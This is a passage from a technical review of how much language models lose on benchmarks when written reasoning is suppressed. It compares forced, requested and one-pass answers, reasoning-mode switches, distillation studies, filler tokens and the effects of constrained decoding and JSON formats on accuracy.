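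The choice of baseline can change which of two models gains more from reasoning if one reasons unasked more than the other. Suppose two models both score 40% on forced answers. The first scores 80% with reasoning and never reasons when asked for the answer alone, so it gains 40 points against either baseline. The second scores 90% with reasoning, a gain of 50 points over forced answers. But it reasons in most of its requested answers, which score 80%, so its gain over those is only 10 points and it appears to need reasoning far less than the first. Among the real models, changing the baseline reversed which of two gained more in 18% of pairs on BIG-Bench Hard, 20% on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500, while changing the prompt template reversed only 4 to 8%.

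The reversals are related to model ability. On MATH-500, Ariel and colleagues found that the gain from reasoning rose by 1.07 points for each extra point of baseline accuracy when measured against forced answers, but by only 0.03 points when measured against requested answers. A plausible explanation for Meincke and colleagues' finding that weaker models benefit most is therefore that stronger models were more likely to be getting part of the benefit already.

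### Converting one gain into the other

If long requested answers score like reasoned answers and short ones like forced answers, a short calculation links the two gains. Let C be a model's accuracy with step-by-step reasoning, F its forced accuracy and w its share of long requested answers. Its requested accuracy is then a mixture, and subtracting that from C gives the gain against requested answers:

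$$C - \left[wC + (1-w)F\right] = (1-w)(C-F)$$

Ariel and colleagues call the right-hand side the corrected gain. In the earlier comparison on 398 competition problems, Qwen4-Max gained 16.0 points against forced answers, and its w was 0.79. Its corrected gain is therefore (1 − 0.79) × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points, close to its measured gain of 2.7 points against requested answers.

The formula is less useful for estimating the one-pass loss from the requested gain. An evaluator who had only the requested gain would divide 2.7 by 0.21 and get 12.9, which is about three points too low. The division magnifies any error more as w approaches 1, and at w = 1 it would mean dividing by zero. An evaluator who needs the one-pass loss therefore has to measure forced answers.

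Qwen4-Max also answered a smaller set of about 100 questions from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with reasoning | Accuracy, requested | Accuracy, forced | Long requested answers, % | Gain over requested | Gain over forced | Corrected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.3 | 94.9 | 90.2 | 76 | 1.4 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| MATH-500 | 98.9 | 95.5 | 83.9 | 76 | 3.3 | 15.0 | 3.6 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 92.0 | 84.0 | 75.9 | 39 | 8.0 | 16.2 | 9.9 |
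| HotpotQA | 66.0 | 63.5 | 63.9 | 1 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Across the 29 models, the correction worked best on competition mathematics. There, ranking models by their gain over forced answers put 84 of the 406 pairs in the wrong order for someone interested in requested answers, while ranking them by the corrected gain put 24 in the wrong order. On GSM8K, the correction reduced the number of wrongly ordered pairs from 83 to 48. On BIG-Bench Hard, it helped only when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

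It failed on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. Ariel and colleagues had held this benchmark back until they finished all their other analyses, which makes the failure more informative. Many HotpotQA answers are long names, so length is a poor sign of reasoning. With a cut-off of 16 tokens, only 20% of long answers contained a reasoning step. A cut-off of 64 tokens missed 87% of the answers that contained one. Reasoning also added a median of only 0.7 points on this benchmark, so small disturbances reversed 21% of pairs.

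These differences matter to a team that can use written reasoning with only some of its models. Ariel and colleagues considered a team that runs a small trial and gives written reasoning to the third of its models that gain most. If the other models will give requested answers but the team chooses by gains over forced answers, it loses an extra 13.1 points per chosen model on MATH-500. Using the corrected gain removes nearly all of that loss. If the other models will give forced answers but the team chooses by gains over requested answers, it loses an extra 2.4 to 3.0 points. The second mistake is more likely for a team that wants typed answers, because most published gains are measured against requested answers.

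A team that doesn't yet know which kind of answer it will use can split its trial. Each model answers 100 questions with reasoning, then answers them again without it, 50 when asked to skip the reasoning and 50 with a forced answer. The measured gain from reasoning then weights the two baselines equally, so it is rarely the best guide but never a very bad one. On GSM8K, the worse of the split trial's two possible losses averaged 1.83 points, against 2.78 for the better single-baseline trial. The split trial also did better on the other three benchmarks, including HotpotQA, and requires nothing extra. A team that has already decided to read one letter from the probabilities has no reason to split, because it needs only the forced baseline.

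### Models that reason with the reasoning mode off

Many models have a switch for their reasoning mode, and evaluators often treat the score with the mode off as the score without reasoning. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, tested what the switch does in six models: three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash. The lowest setting for Gemini-3-Flash is "minimal" instead of off. The researchers used two yes-or-no benchmarks, two multiple-choice and two open-ended. A separate model judged whether the text around the answer contained an explicit inference step, such as a calculation or ruling out an option.

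With the mode off, visible reasoning appeared in 5% of yes-or-no replies, 46% of multiple-choice replies and 99.7% of open-ended ones. An instruction to answer directly without any reasoning reduced these to 0.1%, 5% and 62%. The differences are partly due to the questions, because both open-ended benchmarks were mathematics. To separate the effect of answer format from that of question content, Lei and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions with numeric answers as open-ended and yes-or-no questions for Qwen3-32B. With the mode off, the model reasoned visibly in 87% of replies when choosing among options, 90% when producing the number, and 37% when judging whether a proposed answer was correct.

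A typed answer makes reasoning less likely but doesn't prevent it. With its reasoning mode off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 94.4% on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, but it gave the bare answer to only 0.3% of those questions, so the score doesn't measure its immediate judgement.

*Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found the same in smaller Qwen3 models. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-8B left its reasoning section empty but worked through the problem in the visible reply, sometimes writing "wait" and changing course. Its answers to MATH-500 problems averaged 958 tokens. A language model used as a judge found reasoning in 92 to 100% of replies from three Qwen3 sizes on three benchmarks. The researchers' training method cut the length of such replies in their own models from 1,085 to 585 tokens, but generating 585 tokens still takes 585 forward passes.

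Results for Qwen3-8B show that switching off the reasoning mode can understate the loss from removing written reasoning. On MATH-500, Wang and colleagues measured 92.8% with the mode on and 82.9% with it off, a loss of about 10 points. Ariel and colleagues measured 92.9% with the mode on but only 28.3% when they forced answers, a loss of nearly 65 points. On GPQA, Wang and colleagues found 59.1% with the mode on and 47.9% with it off, while Carlon and colleagues found a one-pass accuracy of 30.8%. The prompts and question sets differ slightly between the studies, but not nearly enough to explain why the forced and one-pass scores are 55 and 17 points below the scores with the mode off.

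A "no thinking" score of this kind measures how well the model does when it writes a shorter solution. It cannot be used to predict what happens when software reads an option letter from the first forward pass, because the model has not yet written any of the solution that produced the higher score.

### When forcing an answer changes it

Forced answers are also an imperfect baseline. Ariel and colleagues point to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which almost never reasoned when asked for the answer alone. It scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked this way and 50.7% when forced to start its reply inside the answer box. Removing reasoning can't explain the 14.5-point rise, so forcing the answer somehow helped this model in another way. Ariel and colleagues warn that neither baseline isolates the effect of reasoning.

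Lei and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that forcing can also lower accuracy. They began the replies of four models with "The answer is" and the opening of a box, then scored the contents of the first box. The table compares this with the two milder conditions. The accuracies are averages over those four models, and the shares of replies with visible reasoning cover all six models.

| Answer type | Accuracy, mode off | Accuracy, told not to reason | Accuracy, reply begun for the model | Replies with reasoning when told not to |
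|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 83.9 | 83.9 | 74.7 | 0.1% |
| Multiple choice | 77.7 | 72.7 | 59.9 | 5.4% |
| Open-ended | 83.8 | 71.6 | 32.8 | 62.0% |

On yes-or-no questions, the instruction alone removed almost all visible reasoning without lowering accuracy. Starting the model's reply with an answer box then lowered accuracy by nine points, so the loss must come from the unfamiliar opening or from the scoring. Some models left the box empty or unclosed, reasoned inside it, or corrected their answer outside it, where the correction didn't count. Much of the further 13-point fall on multiple-choice questions probably has the same cause. The 39-point fall on open-ended questions is different, because 62% of replies still contained reasoning under the instruction alone, and the box removed it.

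A correct forced answer can also be marked wrong because of its form. On BIG-Bench Hard, Ministral 3 8B scored 17.8% on forced answers under Ariel and colleagues' strict rules and 48.5% when they accepted any clear statement of the right option. Reading the probabilities of the valid letters avoids this problem, but not the effect of an unfamiliar opening. For yes-or-no questions, a requested answer may be the better measure if the evaluator checks that the replies contain only the answer. If many replies contain reasoning, discarding them would leave questions that are too easy, because models tend to reason on the questions they find hardest.

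### The loss by type of task

Ariel and colleagues ran eight models with their built-in reasoning switched on, including two from the study by Carlon and colleagues, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. Together, the studies show how much these two reasoning-trained models lose on four tests when their reasoning is suppressed.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | With reasoning | Loss | Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | With reasoning | Loss |
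|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 43.0 | 72.2 | 29.2 | 50.4 | 76.8 | 26.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30.8 | 57.9 | 27.1 | 37.4 | 62.6 | 25.2 |
| GSM8K | 25.9 | 91.9 | 66.0 | 36.1 | 96.3 | 60.2 |
| MATH-500 | 28.3 | 92.9 | 64.6 | 34.5 | 97.5 | 63.0 |

Without reasoning, accuracy falls by more than twice as many points on the mathematics tests as on the multiple-choice tests, partly because a model can guess on multiple-choice questions. A model that knows nothing still gets about 25% on GPQA and 10% on MMLU-Pro, but almost nothing on a problem where it must produce a number. After subtracting these guessing scores, Qwen3-14B keeps about a third of its accuracy on GPQA without reasoning, about the same share as on the two mathematics tests. It keeps about 60% of that accuracy on MMLU-Pro, which covers more subjects. A loss of 25 points on a four-option test can therefore mean that the model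 has lost most of its accuracy above chance.

Tasks that mainly require finding information in a text seem to suffer far less without written reasoning. On HotpotQA, Ariel and colleagues' models scored on average 1.3 points worse with step-by-step reasoning than with forced answers, even though the questions combine several facts. Models appear able to carry out two or three dependent steps over passages already in the prompt in very few forward passes. This is encouraging for cases like the login ticket, which has a similar structure. However, HotpotQA answers could be up to 64 tokens long, and the questions contain no rules with exceptions.

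The losses on mathematics also vary between models. Grade-school problems need only a few steps, well within the theoretical limits for one pass, so Qwen3-14B's 60-point loss on GSM8K probably reflects its training rather than its number of layers. Qwen4-Max answered 90.2% of GSM8K questions correctly with forced answers, a loss of 6.1 points. On MATH-500, its forced accuracy was 83.9%, higher than the 77.2% that the median model in the panel reached with reasoning. Both benchmarks have been public for years, so Qwen4-Max may have seen some of the answers in training, and its figures compare forced answers with prompted reasoning rather than with its built-in reasoning mode. Even so, a stronger model can evidently do in a few tokens much of what a weaker one has to write out.

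## What reasoning training leaves behind for one-pass answers

Qwen4-Max's high forced scores may come from pretraining rather than reasoning training. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a network learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Comparing one model's scores with and without written reasoning can't separate the two influences, because the same weights produce both sets of answers. The retained gain can separate them if the ordinary model in the comparison had the same pretraining.

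### Direct comparisons are few

In the closest published comparison, *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested eight open models on nine sets of multiple-choice questions. They computed a softmax over the option tokens before the model wrote any reasoning and again after each reasoning step. The sets cover everyday common sense (CSQA), yes-or-no questions that combine several facts (StrategyQA), three kinds of story puzzle (MuSR), three sections of the US law school admission test (LSAT), and GPQA.

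Three of the models started from the same 32-billion-parameter pretrained network, Qwen2.5-32B. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct is the ordinary chat release. QwQ-32B learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. The table gives their accuracies in percent, next to the score a model would get by guessing.

| Test | Guessing | Ordinary, one pass | QwQ, one pass | R1-Distill, one pass | QwQ, with reasoning | R1-Distill, with reasoning |
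|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 20 | 87 | 84 | 19 | 87 | 86 |
| StrategyQA | 50 | 69 | 73 | 47 | 81 | 78 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 33 | 58 | 61 | 22 | 75 | 89 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 50 | 64 | 65 | 61 | 71 | 69 |
| MuSR, object placement | 25 | 53 | 46 | 53 | 50 | 54 |
| LSAT, analytical reasoning | 20 | 34 | 40 | 37 | 93 | 80 |
| LSAT, logical reasoning | 20 | 85 | 86 | 79 | 92 | 85 |
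| LSAT, reading comprehension | 20 | 87 | 85 | 86 | 90 | 86 |
| GPQA | 25 | 36 | 40 | 38 | 64 | 61 |
| Average | 29 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 49.1 | 78.1 | 76.4 |

QwQ's retained gain averages 0.8 points, and its suppression loss averages 13.7. When both models wrote out their reasoning, QwQ scored 78.1% and the ordinary model scored 65.3%, so only about 6% of that 12.8-point lead remained in one pass. On individual sets, the retained gain ranges from −7 to +6 points. Each MuSR set has 250 questions, so every accuracy has a margin of error of about six points, and these differences may be noise.

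The analytical section of the LSAT shows the pattern most clearly. Test-takers must order or group people and things under a list of constraints, which takes many steps that each depend on earlier ones. With written reasoning, QwQ scored 93% and the ordinary model 36%. In one pass, they scored 40% and 34%. Reasoning training added 57 points when the models could write out their reasoning and at most about 6 when they couldn't, as the serial-depth argument predicts.

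R1-Distill-Qwen-32B did much worse, with a retained gain of −14.6 points. Nearly all of the loss comes from three sets, CSQA, StrategyQA and team allocation, where it scored no better than guessing. On the other six it averaged 59.0%, against 59.8% for the ordinary model.

Smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning did even worse. R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 26.8% in one pass and never scored more than a point above guessing on any set, while the ordinary Llama model of the same size averaged 52.8%. With written reasoning, R1-Distill-Llama-8B did better than the ordinary model, averaging 58.3% to its 52.7%. Anyone choosing between the two on their usual benchmark scores would therefore pick R1-Distill-Llama-8B, even though it is useless as a one-pass classifier.

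Other studies pair the same kinds of release but score the models' written responses. For example, *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) pairs "thinking" and ordinary releases within model families and uses 15,282 annotated full responses. The direct evidence on retained gain for pairs with a shared base therefore comes from only three models, one trained by reinforcement learning and two by imitation.

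### Sharper knowledge, better writing or an unfamiliar task

Reasoning training could affect immediate answers in at least three ways. It might improve the model's internal knowledge, making good answers more likely even without writing. It might only teach the model to use written steps well. Or it might make immediate answers unfamiliar, because the model has learned to always write something first. Each of these effects would lead to different results.

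| Main effect of reasoning training | Retained gain | A better-suited opening for the reply | Brief training on immediate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharper knowledge | Positive, for facts as well as puzzles | Helps both models about equally | The lead remains |
| Better use of written steps | About zero | Helps both models about equally | Both models improve about equally |
| Unfamiliarity with immediate answers | Negative | Helps the reasoning-trained model far more | Most of the deficit disappears |

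The effects can also occur together. QwQ's average is nearly zero, as expected if reinforcement learning had taught it only to reason in writing. But a gain in knowledge offset by an equal loss from unfamiliarity with one-pass answers would produce the same average, and Lewis-Lim and colleagues' figures can't rule that out.

*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) supports the idea of sharper knowledge, arguing that reinforcement learning gives models better access to facts already stored in their weights. In its main tests, models are told to answer factual questions with a single name and no reasoning. These requested answers have the weaknesses already described, and the finding doesn't obviously carry over to models rewarded for long solutions. QwQ scored three points below the ordinary model on CSQA, where sharper everyday knowledge should have helped.

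Unfamiliarity with answering in one pass explains the imitation-trained models' results far better than lost knowledge does. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B answered 86% of CSQA questions correctly after writing, so it had the knowledge, and the ordinary model reached 87% without writing first. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also answered 86% of the reading comprehension questions correctly in one pass, so it could pick a letter immediately in some cases. Lack of knowledge alone doesn't explain its 22% on team allocation, which is well below the 33% expected from guessing.

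The initial probabilities fit this account. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how evenly each model spread its probability over the options before writing, from 0 (complete certainty) to 1 (an even spread). On CSQA, the imitation-trained models averaged 0.59, the ordinary models 0.14 and the models trained by reinforcement learning 0.13. Written reasoning changed the imitation-trained models' answers in 65% of cases, compared with about 25% for the other two groups. The researchers note that the imitation-trained models, unlike the others, had no later training on human preferences. The lack of ordinary chat training, rather than the reasoning they imitated, may therefore have hurt their immediate answers.

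A network that could do a task can still score near chance because of how the software reads its answer. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues at PayPal, 2026) describes a model that sorts records of coding sessions for a training collection. The researchers gave a 27-billion-parameter network a new output layer and trained it on two yes-or-no questions. When they asked it to choose among eight subject areas, it scored 14%, where guessing gives 12.5%. A much smaller released model, whose output layer had been trained on a wider range of questions, scored 59% with no training on the task. Once the researchers included the eight-way question in training, the large model reached 69.5% on a separate test.

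Recent large models seem to lose little accuracy from being unused to answering in one pass. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Decision Models*, compared one-pass answers from Qwen3.5 models, which have a built-in reasoning mode, before and after training them to answer that way. The training added 15.8 points of accuracy in the smallest model but only 2.3 in the 27-billion-parameter model, which already had 97% of its trained accuracy beforehand. If reasoning training had badly damaged the large model's immediate answers, training it to answer in one pass should have recovered far more. However, the comparison doesn't include a matching model without reasoning training, so it limits how large the damage could be but doesn't measure how much of the benefit of reasoning training remains in one-pass answers.

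### What the controlled distillation study measured

The imitation-trained models differ from their ordinary counterparts in more than their exposure to reasoning. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, removed most of the other differences. They had one teacher model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer every training question twice, once with its reasoning mode on and once with it off. They then trained copies of the same Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one set of answers or the other. The questions came from a general collection of 1.3 million and a mathematics collection of 300,000.

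At 14 billion parameters, training on the general collection with reasoning raised accuracy on multiple-choice mathematics from 76.2% to 90.9%, and on general multiple-choice questions from 82.3% to 90.4%. At 0.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the general questions fell from 49.6% to 43.5%. In these tests, each student could write as much as its training had taught it to, and three other models then extracted the final answer from the text and judged whether it was correct. The results therefore don't show how much of the gain remains when a student must answer in one pass.

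The comparison is between long and short written solutions, because even the student models trained without reasoning weren't giving one-pass answers. Qwen3 models write out much of their working when reasoning mode is off, so the "off" answers probably contained steps for the students to copy.

In a more relevant condition, the researchers shuffled the two kinds of answer together, with 25 to 50% of the examples containing reasoning. The students improved on mathematics, while their replies stayed about as short as those of students that had seen no reasoning. Training on long solutions evidently helped with short ones. The students may have computed better within each pass, or they may have chosen better which steps to write in the same space. When more than 50% of the examples contained reasoning, the students switched to long reasoning.

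Small student models trained on the reasoning in the mathematics collection got worse at general questions, even though they could write before answering. At 0.5 billion parameters, they scored 30.8% on general multiple-choice questions, while students trained on short answers to the same mathematics questions scored 45.7%. The mathematical content can't explain the difference because both groups saw it. At 14 billion parameters, the reasoning group led by 8.7 points, so harm in a small model is poor evidence about a large one.

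Reading the option letters from the first pass of both groups of students would measure retained gain more cleanly than any test so far, because both groups share the same base model, questions and teacher. Boizard and colleagues have released their code and both sets of answers, so other researchers could make this measurement.

### Training the single pass directly

If reasoning training does little for immediate answers, developers can train those answers directly. Ding and colleagues trained Bongard this way. It has a 7-billion-parameter network adapted from Google's Gemma 3 and an added output layer that scores the options. None of its three training stages teaches it to write reasoning.

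In the first stage, the model learned from questions with known answers. The second stage trained it to represent different wordings of the same material in similar ways, which raised accuracy on unseen rewordings from 75.7% to 85.9%. In the third, the model learned to predict the results of candidate actions. Software supplied those results by carrying out the actions in simulated environments or by exact calculation, so the model could learn from results that may take many steps to work out. Accuracy on a fixed set of such problems rose from 50.6% to 64.8%. Each gain was measured between successive versions of one model, on the skills that stage targeted. The gains are evidence that training can improve one-pass judgement, but they don't show how reasoning training would have compared.

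A reasoning-trained model can also supply its own training targets. Duan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *General Decision Models*, had a model reason about each question twice, recorded the probabilities of the options after each run, and averaged them. They then trained the same model to produce that average at its first answer token, from the question alone. For the login ticket, if one run ended with 90% on billing and the other with 70%, the target for billing would be 80%. The method needs no correct answers from people. A small penalty keeps the model close to its original one-pass probabilities.

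The test set was JEVal, a collection of 11,257 questions. Accuracy was measured on the 10,938 that are multiple-choice or yes-or-no; the rest ask for a rating on a scale. Qwen3.8-27B scored 73.8% with its reasoning mode off and 79.5% with it on. After the training, it scored 79.2% in a single pass. The smaller Qwen3.5-4B went from 61.4% to 71.9%, slightly above its 70.7% with reasoning. On these averages, the trained models got nearly all the benefit of written reasoning in a single pass.

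The averages hide large differences between kinds of task. On questions about a user's intent, the emotion in a message or the harmfulness of a request, the trained model recovered most of the improvement from reasoning. On GPQA and MMLU-Pro it recovered a quarter or less. Duan and colleagues conclude that the method teaches the model to weigh options but not to calculate intermediate results. A model trained on "C" as the answer to an arithmetic problem still has to do the arithmetic, without writing out the steps. The method also passes on the teacher's weaknesses. For example, training lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

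Chen and colleagues found a similar division with different data. Before any training, their 27-billion-parameter model scored 89.1% in one pass and 96.9% with reasoning on one set of unfamiliar decision rules. On another set, it scored 87.5% in one pass and 96.8% with reasoning. On comparisons of dates and numbers, three models scored 56 to 66% in one pass and 98 to 100% with reasoning.

To narrow the gap, they had a teacher model answer each of its own invented questions four times and used the shares of its votes as targets, so three votes for B and one for A became 75% and 25%. Training on these targets and more varied ordinary data raised one-pass accuracy by 1.8 points on new decision rules and 1.5 points on questions labelled by people, compared with equally long training on the basic data. The reasoning targets may account for only part of these gains, since the training data changed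 too. For the Gemma model in the study, the gains were below one point and could have been due to chance.

*Our Own Jev* tests another way to bring reasoning into training. Weng and colleagues trained three networks to answer with an option letter and, as a secondary task, to write a short explanation, which the networks never produce in use. On the 111 public hard questions of a benchmark called JevBench, the models with 1, 2 and 35 billion parameters scored 54.1%, 61.3% and 79.3%. The larger models also had different designs and pretraining, and the researchers didn't train versions without the explanations, so the results don't show whether the explanations helped. Two other systems that use the same 35-billion-parameter network, with no training described, scored 65.8% and 73.0%.

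The paired tests are more useful as a warning about small evaluations. When the researchers retrained the 2-billion-parameter model on a later release of the data, its score rose from 61.3% to 73.0%, a larger gain than many papers report for one method over another. They calculate that a test of 111 questions can't reliably detect differences smaller than about ten points between two runs of the same recipe. A test that small would therefore miss a retained gain the size of QwQ's.

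### Different bases, templates and empty reasoning blocks

A fair comparison pairs each reasoning-trained model with its ordinary counterpart, which isn't always the one with the matching name. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) lists a counterpart for each model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The counterpart of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is a Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics, but Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested the general Qwen2.5 model instead. Their 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair shows a deficit of 28 points, some of which may come from the mathematical specialisation. Specialisation can't be the whole explanation, because the Llama pair doesn't have this mismatch and still shows a deficit of 26 points.

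Even well-matched releases differ in their later training. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses questions from South Korea's college entrance exam, checked whether this matters by scoring the effect of reasoning in eight model families in two ways. It first compared separate ordinary and thinking releases, then used the ordinary release alone, with and without a request to solve the problem in writing. Five families stayed in the same category of high, middle or low. The other three changed category, in both directions, and one score fell from +0.8 to −16.6. The paper treats the changes as noise rather than a consistent bias, but noise on that scale could easily hide a gain retained from reasoning training or create a false one.

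Comparing models from different generations is riskier, because newer ones usually have better pretraining as well as more reasoning training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining. It linked reinforcement learning to control over what the written reasoning contains. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects further evidence that models do better without written reasoning if they predicted text better before fine-tuning. Qwen4-Max's strong forced answers would fit this pattern.

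The text around the question can also favour one model. To make DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b answer immediately with a letter, *Reasoning Theater* used a different opening for each, choosing the one that most often produced one of the four letters. With the same opening for both, the results might have reflected how well it suited each model. Duan and colleagues avoided chat templates, the fixed text that software puts around a user's message, including markers for the start and end of the reasoning. They instead ended a plain-text prompt with the start of an answer, up to an opening bracket.

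A template may also ignore the evaluator's instructions. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the template of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct produces the same prompt whether the reasoning switch is on or off. The model then writes its reasoning with a closing marker but no opening one, so software that looks for a matching pair would miss it.

Many evaluators suppress reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block, which is an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them. How a model responds to it depends on its training. DeepSeek-R1 learned to fill the block, so an empty one is unusual input. Qwen3 models tend to move the solution into the visible reply, which is why Lei and colleagues counted empty blocks and visible reasoning separately. The option letters may then hold little of the total probability at the start of the reply. An ordinary model has no such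 block and would face neither problem, so its lead over the reasoning-trained model could come entirely from the markers.

### Tokens with no content

Tokens that carry no information about the question can also change an immediate answer. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) put fixed sequences, such as counting numbers or lists of animals, between the question and the answer. They tested 13 recent models on multiplication, nested arithmetic and counting variables in code, and the filler raised accuracy by up to 13 points. The software supplies these tokens as input, so the network can process them together with the question, and an option letter read afterwards would still be a one-pass answer.

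Filler tokens add room for parallel computation, so a model can do some useful work before the answer without writing readable steps. The benefit may also have other causes. In one multiplication test, filler still helped when researchers prevented the filler positions from attending to the question, so the model could not have used those positions to work on it. Effects also varied by task and model. For Qwen3-235B, every kind of filler helped with counting variables, but none helped with nested arithmetic. Lists of words cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to almost zero because the model stopped giving short answers.

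Baherwani and colleagues also tried to train Qwen3-235B to make better use of filler. Reinforcement learning made the model strongly favor particular tokens, but neither reinforcement learning nor training on examples produced a lasting benefit in their tests. A one-pass score therefore depends on the exact prompt as well as the model, and two models' scores may differ for reasons unrelated to training if they receive different amounts of template text.

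## Format rules when the model still has room to reason

The text around a question can change a model's answer even when the model is free to write out its reasoning. A schema for assigning tickets to teams might have one field for the analysis and another for the team. The model can still reason in writing, so any accuracy lost compared with an ordinary written reply is due to the format. If the schema has only the team field, the model can't write out its reasoning, and the same comparison measures the combined loss from the format and the missing reasoning. Many results on structured output don't separate these two losses, which explains much of the disagreement about whether schemas harm accuracy.

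### How masking can change an answer

At each step, constrained decoding sets the probability of every invalid token to zero and rescales the rest:

$$p_{\text{masked}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,v(x_t)}{\sum_u p(u \mid x_{<t})\,v(u)}$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $v$ is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. For a single option letter, this is the same as the softmax over A, B, C and D. Masking creates a new problem for longer answers because it allows any token that could lead to a valid output, however unlikely the model is to finish that way.

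In an invented example, the schema for the login ticket accepts only the full names of the four teams, and the model has correctly concluded that the case is about an unpaid bill. The model gives a 40% probability to starting its answer with "billing" and 60% to starting with "account", because it would usually continue to "accounting". The schema allows both starts because one team is called "account access". After "account", the model gives 95% to "ing" and 5% to " access". The software blocks "ing" because no team is called "accounting", so the probability of " access" rises from 5% to 100%.

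| Reply | No mask | Token-by-token mask | Whole answers rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| billing | 40% | 40% | 93% |
| accounting | 57% | 0% | 0% |
| account access | 3% | 60% | 7% |

The mask has turned a reply that the model would give 3% of the time into its most common one. The last column rescales the model's own probabilities for complete valid answers, so "billing" gets 0.40 / 0.43. Methods that aim for this result usually have to approximate it, because a typical grammar allows too many outputs to add up all their probabilities. With four team names, the software could calculate all four probabilities.

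The damage also depends on how the replies are scored. A person would accept "accounting" as meaning billing, and would mark 97% of the unmasked replies right but only 40% of the masked ones. A program that accepts only exact team names would mark 40% right in both cases.

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar hypothetical case from arithmetic. A model is about to write "89,000", but the schema forbids the comma, so the model adds an extra zero and writes "890000".

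### The dispute over JSON

In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported that answering in JSON, a common text format for records made of named fields, badly damages reasoning. They compared ordinary text with two kinds of JSON. In one, the prompt asked for a record with a reasoning field and an answer field. In the other, they switched on JSON mode, a setting some providers offer to keep replies in valid JSON. A second model, Claude 3 Haiku, extracted the answers so that odd phrasing wouldn't count as an error. The table gives average accuracies in percent on GSM8K and on Last Letter, a task in which the model joins the last letters of four names.

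| Model | Last Letter, text | JSON requested | JSON mode | GSM8K, text | JSON requested | JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.7 | 25.2 | 1.8 | 76.6 | 49.3 | 29.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 65.4 | 77.0 | 0.7 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.1 | 28.0 | 7.6 | 74.7 | 48.9 | 65.4 |

Gemini's Last Letter score fell to almost zero in JSON mode but rose to 77% when the prompt merely asked for JSON, so writing JSON can't have caused the drop. Tam and colleagues found that all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's Last Letter replies in JSON mode put the answer field before the reasoning field.

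Because the model fills in the fields from left to right, putting the answer field before the reasoning field makes it answer before it reasons, just as a forced answer does. The near-zero Last Letter scores are therefore mostly suppression loss. A developer could easily miss the problem, because software that reads JSON generally treats the two orders as the same record.

Syntax errors explain another part of the drop. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% on GSM8K in text and 23.4% when the prompt asked for JSON with these fields, but 60% of its JSON replies had syntax errors. Having a model repair them raised the score by 44.8 points. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini made almost no syntax errors, so such errors can't explain their losses.

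Tam and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini with a newer feature that enforces a complete schema. Compared with its text answers, the model scored 2.9 points lower on GSM8K, 1.1 lower on Shuffled Objects, which tests whether a model can track swaps, and 3.0 higher on Last Letter. In JSON mode, it had scored between 6 and 8 points lower than with text on each of the three tasks.

JSON mode often helped in Tam and colleagues' classification tasks, which are closer to ticket routing. On DDXPlus, which asks for one of 49 diagnoses, Gemini scored 41.6% in text and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that narrowing the set of possible answers prevents mistakes in choosing one.

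In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, a company that sells structured-generation software. He found that a JSON-mode prompt for Llama included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, list the fields or mention JSON. He also objected to using a second model to extract the answers. On the same set of saved Llama replies, a strict text pattern counted 35% as correct, Claude 57%, and a more flexible set of patterns 61%, so the choice of parser alone changed the score by up to 26 points.

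Kurt then wrote a prompt that showed the record, put the reasoning first and included a worked example. On Last Letter, Llama 3 8B scored 73% when the prompt only requested this record and 77% when software enforced it. Structured output also scored higher in his other two comparisons, 78% to 77% on GSM8K and 44% to 41% on Shuffled Objects. Last Letter has 150 questions, so the four-point lead amounts to six questions and could be due to chance. But 77% is far above the 7.6% that Tam and colleagues measured in JSON mode.

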